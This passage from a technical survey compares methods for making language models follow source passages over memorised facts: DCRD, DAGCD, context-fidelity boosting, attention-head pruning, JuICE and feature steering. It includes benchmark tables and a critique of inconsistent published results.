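Zhou and colleagues, who built ConflictKG, also developed dynamic cognitive reconciliation decoding (DCRD). It uses a trained classifier to choose between two ways of generating an answer:

1. For each attention head, the system calculates the average attention weight on the source tokens, a_c, and on the output tokens, a_o. The head's score is a_o / (a_c + a_o).
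2. A neural network with a single layer takes the scores of all the heads and predicts whether the source conflicts with memory.
3. If it predicts no conflict, the model uses greedy decoding. Otherwise the model uses a form of CAD with strength α / (1 + λŝ), where ŝ is the average of the heads' scores.

Zhou and colleagues call the score "contextual fidelity" and intend the correction to weaken as the model relies more on the source. The printed formula does the reverse, because the score is high when attention falls on the output. The mistake has limited consequences because the classifier can learn either direction, and the correction's strength stays between 0.5 and 1 at the recommended α = λ = 1.

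The table shows accuracy on altered and unaltered ConflictKG passages, as judged by GPT-4o. The times are averages for 1,000 NQ-Swap questions, apparently with Llama2-7B.

| Method | Llama2-7B: altered | Llama2-7B: unaltered | Llama3-8B: altered | Llama3-8B: unaltered | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.8% | 78.1% | 58.3% | 77.5% | Not given |
| CAD | 72.9% | 82.0% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 0.50 |
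| AdaCAD | 61.4% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 74.4% | 0.52 |
| COIECD | 68.8% | 82.9% | 67.2% | 77.6% | 2.4 |
| DCRD | 74.8% | 87.3% | 73.8% | 85.0% | 0.96 |

DCRD has the best accuracy in every column, but its gain on unaltered passages is surprising. When the classifier correctly predicts no conflict, DCRD gives the same answer as greedy decoding. The 9-point gain for Llama2-7B must therefore come from passages that the classifier wrongly labelled as conflicting. The classifier was correct on 84.7% of inputs. If it mislabelled 15% of the unaltered passages, the correction would have to change a net 60% of those answers from wrong to right. That could happen if the classifier tends to mislabel the passages that greedy decoding gets wrong.

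The classifier also has to be quite accurate to be worth using. When Zhou and colleagues removed it and applied the correction to every input, Llama2-7B scored 78.6% on ConflictKG as a whole, compared with 81.1% for the full method. A classifier that used layer 16 activations was right 76.5% of the time, and the model scored 77.8% with it, lower than with no classifier.

A team would probably need to train DCRD's classifier on its own kind of documents. After training on NQ-Swap, DCRD scored 76.9% on ConflictKG, slightly below the 77.5% scored by plain CAD, which needs no training.

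The extra time is also hard to predict from these figures. Every NQ-Swap passage contains a conflict, so most answers take DCRD's slower path, while answers from ordinary documents would mostly take the faster one. COIECD needs the same two model runs as CAD, so its 2.4 seconds probably reflects how the researchers programmed it. Another team measured 0.45 seconds per answer for COIECD, though on different questions and possibly different hardware.

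### Finding the right words through attention

In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a decoding method that doesn't require running the model without the source. They found that when a model answered wrongly from a passage, the first token of the correct answer ranked second to fourth in 43% of cases and in the top ten in 66%.

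DAGCD, a method from Huang and colleagues, uses attention to identify which source tokens a model is using. For each source token, it calculates the share of a head's attention to the source that falls on that token. A logistic regression classifier then uses these shares, from the ten most informative heads, to predict whether the model is using the token. They trained it on 100 examples from questions that a model got wrong without the passage and right with it. The classifier separated answer tokens from other source tokens with an AUC above 0.96, including on other question sets.

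The method then raises the probabilities of the tokens it has picked out:

P′ = P + α · H · U,

where H is the entropy of the model's predictions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. U divides the boost among the chosen tokens, and only those already in the model's top ten can receive any. Suppose H is 0.1 and the whole boost goes to 1906 in the example with the wrong date. With α = 2, the setting for base models, 1906 rises from 0.36 to 0.56 and still loses to 1903 at 0.59. With α = 4, the setting for instruction-tuned models, it rises to 0.76 and wins.

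On NQ-Swap, DAGCD raised the base version of Mistral-7B from 39.8% to 69.5%. The gain for the instruction-tuned version was much smaller, from 66.9% to 71.4%, and Llama2-7B-Chat gained only 1.5 points. The method also lowered scores on some ordinary questions. On TriviaQA, Llama2-7B-Chat fell from 71.7% to 69.2% and the base Mistral-7B from 59.5% to 56.8%. The paper's results section mentions improvements on summaries, but its limitations section calls summarisation unexplored.

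### A bonus for words in the source

An even simpler idea is to favour any token that appears in the source. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, borrowed it from watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in generated text by raising the logits of chosen tokens. Their method has three versions:

- **Static** boosting adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every token that occurs in the source.
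- **Context-aware** boosting sets one amount for the whole output, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence at the start.
- **Token-aware** boosting divides that amount unevenly. A source token gets more if it receives more attention or if its vector is more similar to those of the other source tokens.

In the example with the wrong date, the logit for 1906 is 0.5 below the logit for 1903, so a static boost of more than 0.5 to the passage's tokens prevents the override. But if the passage also mentions that Curie received her doctorate in 1903, both years get the same boost and the override remains. Dates cause a further problem in models such as Llama 2, which split numbers into single digits. A long document will usually contain both a 3 and a 6, so boosting its tokens can't favour one year over the other.

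Boosting did well on news summaries. On XSum, the context-aware version had FactKB scores of 56.0 with Mistral-7B, compared with 39.2 for CAD, 55.0 with Llama2-13B, compared with 26.9, and 66.9 with Llama3-8B, compared with 45.8. On CNN-DM, the two methods were within 3 points of each other. Summaries may score higher on a faithfulness measure because they stay close to the source's wording, which boosting encourages.

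The results are less favourable for question answering. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned models with static boosting. NQ-Synth is the set of passages that Wang and colleagues rewrote to match a model's memory.

| Model | NQ-Swap: CAD | NQ-Swap: AdaCAD | NQ-Swap: boosting | NQ-Synth: CAD | NQ-Synth: AdaCAD | NQ-Synth: boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 73.8% | 36.1% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
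| Llama2-13B | 44.9% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.5% | 86.5% | 34.9% | 66.8% | 48.4% | 73.1% |

Boosting performs worse than CAD where the source contradicts the model's memory, which is where overrides occur. This is probably because CAD lowers the score of the remembered answer, while boosting only raises the scores of competing answers. A boost large enough to outweigh a strongly remembered answer would also favour every irrelevant word in the source. The study gives no results for ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show whether boosting prevents any overrides.

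Static boosting took 1.38 seconds to produce a CNN-DM summary, compared with 2.00 seconds for the context-aware version and 10.39 for the token-aware version. Yet Zhang and colleagues estimate that the token-aware version adds less than 0.01% to the number of operations. Operation count is therefore a poor predictor of delay, at least for methods that read attention weights at every step.

### Why the published comparisons disagree

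Zhang and colleagues report that COIECD with Mistral-7B answered 3.15% of NQ-Swap questions correctly, while Zhou and colleagues report 56.0%. The next table lists results for Mistral-7B on NQ-Swap from four studies.

| Study | Version of Mistral-7B | Grading | Greedy | CAD | AdaCAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Base | Exact match | 56.9% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 58.1% |
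| Huang and colleagues | Base | Exact match | 39.8% | 27.0% | – | 59.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Not specified | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 48.1% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Instruct | Exact match | 64.7% | 67.9% | 64.0% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Instruct | Exact match | 66.9% | 52.0% | – | 72.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Instruct | "Accuracy" | – | 50.1% | 73.8% | 3.15% |

Three differences in set-up seem too small to explain the 3.15%. Zhang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, but so did Huang and colleagues, who got 72.8%. The grading also differs, yet COIECD scored close to 60% under exact match, which is usually the strictest method. Zhang and colleagues also drew tokens at random from the most probable ones instead of always taking the top one. When Yuan and colleagues tried the same kind of sampling with COIECD on Natural Questions, accuracy fell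 only from 47.4% to 46.2%, though with a different model. A programming error or an unsuitable prompt seems more likely, because COIECD also scored 1.5% and 6.3% with the other two models in the boosting study.

Results for CAD are just as inconsistent. With the base version of Llama2-13B, Wang and colleagues found that CAD raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 54.9% to 80.4%. Huang and colleagues found a change from 49.02% to 49.07%, and almost no effect on their other Llama models. A very small α would produce this result, as would mistakenly leaving the document in the second prompt. But CAD lowered Mistral-7B's score in the same study, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, DAGCD's large lead over CAD on the Llama models is not good evidence that DAGCD is the better method.

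Jiang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they ran several methods on the same models with the same prompts and grading. They included *CoCoA*, by Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, which sets the strength for each token based on how much the two distributions diverge and the confidence of each. They also tested their own method, adaptive regime routing (ARR). The table gives exact-match scores on the same questions they used to test CAD at different strengths.

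| Method | Llama3-8B: right answer from a correct passage | Llama3-8B: overrides of a false passage | Mistral-7B: right answer from a correct passage | Mistral-7B: overrides of a false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 64.75% | 4.50% | 82.75% | 5.25% |
| AdaCAD | 48.50% | 3.25% | 83.25% | 2.25% |
| COIECD | 35.00% | 1.75% | 72.75% | 1.00% |
| CoCoA | 30.00% | 1.00% | 32.00% | 0.50% |
| ARR | 76.75% | 33.25% | 82.00% | 22.50% |

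AdaCAD more than halved Mistral-7B's overrides without doing worse on correct passages, though CAD with a fixed α of 0.25 did slightly better. For Llama3-8B, AdaCAD did less damage than the fixed α but also removed fewer overrides. Averaged over five question sets, COIECD and CoCoA scored below greedy decoding on all four main models, while AdaCAD scored below it on three and 0.1 points above it on the fourth. As with CAD, exact-match scores overstate the harm to a reader.

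A team could easily mistake ARR for an improved CAD. ARR strengthens the source only if the model's top answer is more probable with the source than without it. Otherwise it moves the scores back towards memory. In the example with the wrong date, the top probability is 0.59 with the passage and 0.91 without it, so ARR would favour 1903 even more than ordinary decoding does. This may suit a system that has to resist false documents, but it makes a summariser less faithful.

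### Switching off attention heads

The remaining methods change the model's internal computation before it produces any scores. Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some attention heads mainly promote remembered answers and others mainly promote answers from the context. Their method, PH3, looks for these heads by patching: copying activations from one run of the model into another and observing how the answer changes. To make the model follow its source, PH3 then prunes the heads that promote remembered answers by setting their output to zero.

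Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles of these heads are less fixed than this. They worked with Gemma-2b, a small open model, and questions about capital cities. One kind of prompt contained a single false sentence, and the other a coherent paragraph arguing for the false answer. They switched off one head at a time and measured the change in the probability of the answer given in the prompt. These are the four heads with the largest effect on single sentences:

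| Head switched off | Single false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads look like memory heads in the first column. In the second, switching off two of them made the model less likely to follow the prompt. Real documents resemble the paragraphs more than the single sentences, so a team that uses short test statements to pick which heads to switch off could increase overrides in its pipeline. But the table covers only four heads in one small model and doesn't show how common such reversals are.

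Switching off more heads at once can also work less well than switching off a few. A test with the opposite aim tried to make the model give its remembered answer despite a coherent false paragraph. Changing the single best head raised the probability of that answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Each head's input depends on the heads in earlier layers, so after those change, a later head may no longer behave as it did when tested alone.

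Pruning can also make answers less accurate when there is no conflict. In one comparison on six sets of factual questions, a version of PH3 that promotes memory raised average accuracy from 0.2% to 42.4% when coherent false paragraphs preceded the questions, but lowered it from 78.1% to 61.2% on the same questions with no false context.

### Running the model twice

Li, Chen and Tong designed a method called JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice") to avoid these problems. It first scores every head on a small set of examples (four in their main experiments) covering different kinds of conflict. It then discards any head that, on average, pushes the answer the wrong way for at least one kind of conflict, and selects the best few of the rest, typically five.

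To generate text, the model first runs unchanged while the system saves the outputs of the selected heads. The model then runs again, and the system adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head's output. A negative multiple weakens the head. Because the saved outputs come from an unaltered run, changes to early heads don't distort the corrections to later ones.

Li, Chen and Tong report that JuICE consistently improves on earlier methods, both for following the context and for following memory, across 11 datasets and six open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The second run takes about as much computation as the first, and the team using JuICE has to choose the multiples on a validation set. Because JuICE can steer a model towards either the context or memory, using the wrong sign would increase overrides.

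Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, whose conflict probes worked best in a model's middle layers, steer the model by changing features instead of whole attention heads. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. Each feature is meant to represent something more specific than a head or a single activation does. The method finds features that are more active when the model answers from the passage and others that are more active when it answers from memory. During generation, it strengthens the first group and weakens the second. The method requires an autoencoder for the exact model and layer, and changing a feature may affect other behaviour that depends on it.

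The experiments on pruning, JuICE and feature steering used question answering and similar short completions. They don't show whether the same heads or features control a date in the middle of a 150-token summary, or what happens to the rest of the text. A team trying one of these methods on a summariser should therefore count overrides and also compare whole summaries of unaltered documents.

### What each method needs

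Like CAD, all of these methods need an open model or unusually detailed access. AdaCAD is the easiest to add for a team that already runs CAD, because it uses the same two sets of logits and needs no training. Methods that use attention weights take more engineering, since the fastest software for running language models often doesn't return these weights.

| Method | Logits | Access inside the model | Training or fitting | Extra time |
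|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | Two runs | None | None, though summaries need a minimum α | 0.52 s per answer, against 0.50 s for CAD |
| COIECD | Two runs | None | None, but two settings to choose | 0.45 to 2.4 s per answer in different studies |
| DCRD | Two runs if it predicts a conflict | Attention weights | A classifier trained on labelled conflicts | 0.96 s per answer |
| DAGCD | One run | Attention weights | A classifier trained on about 100 examples | No second run |
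| Static boosting | One run | None | None, but the boost needs tuning | 1.38 s per news summary |
| Context-aware boosting | One run, plus a comparison at the start | None | None, but the range of boosts needs tuning | 2.00 s per news summary |
| Token-aware boosting | As above | Attention weights and token vectors | As above | 10.39 s per news summary |
| Pruning heads (PH3) | To select heads | Outputs of attention heads | A search for the heads to prune | No second run |
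| JuICE | To select heads | Outputs of attention heads | Four examples to select heads, and a validation set | A second run |
| Feature steering | None for the steering itself | Activations | A sparse autoencoder for the model, and examples to select features | A small calculation at each edited layer |
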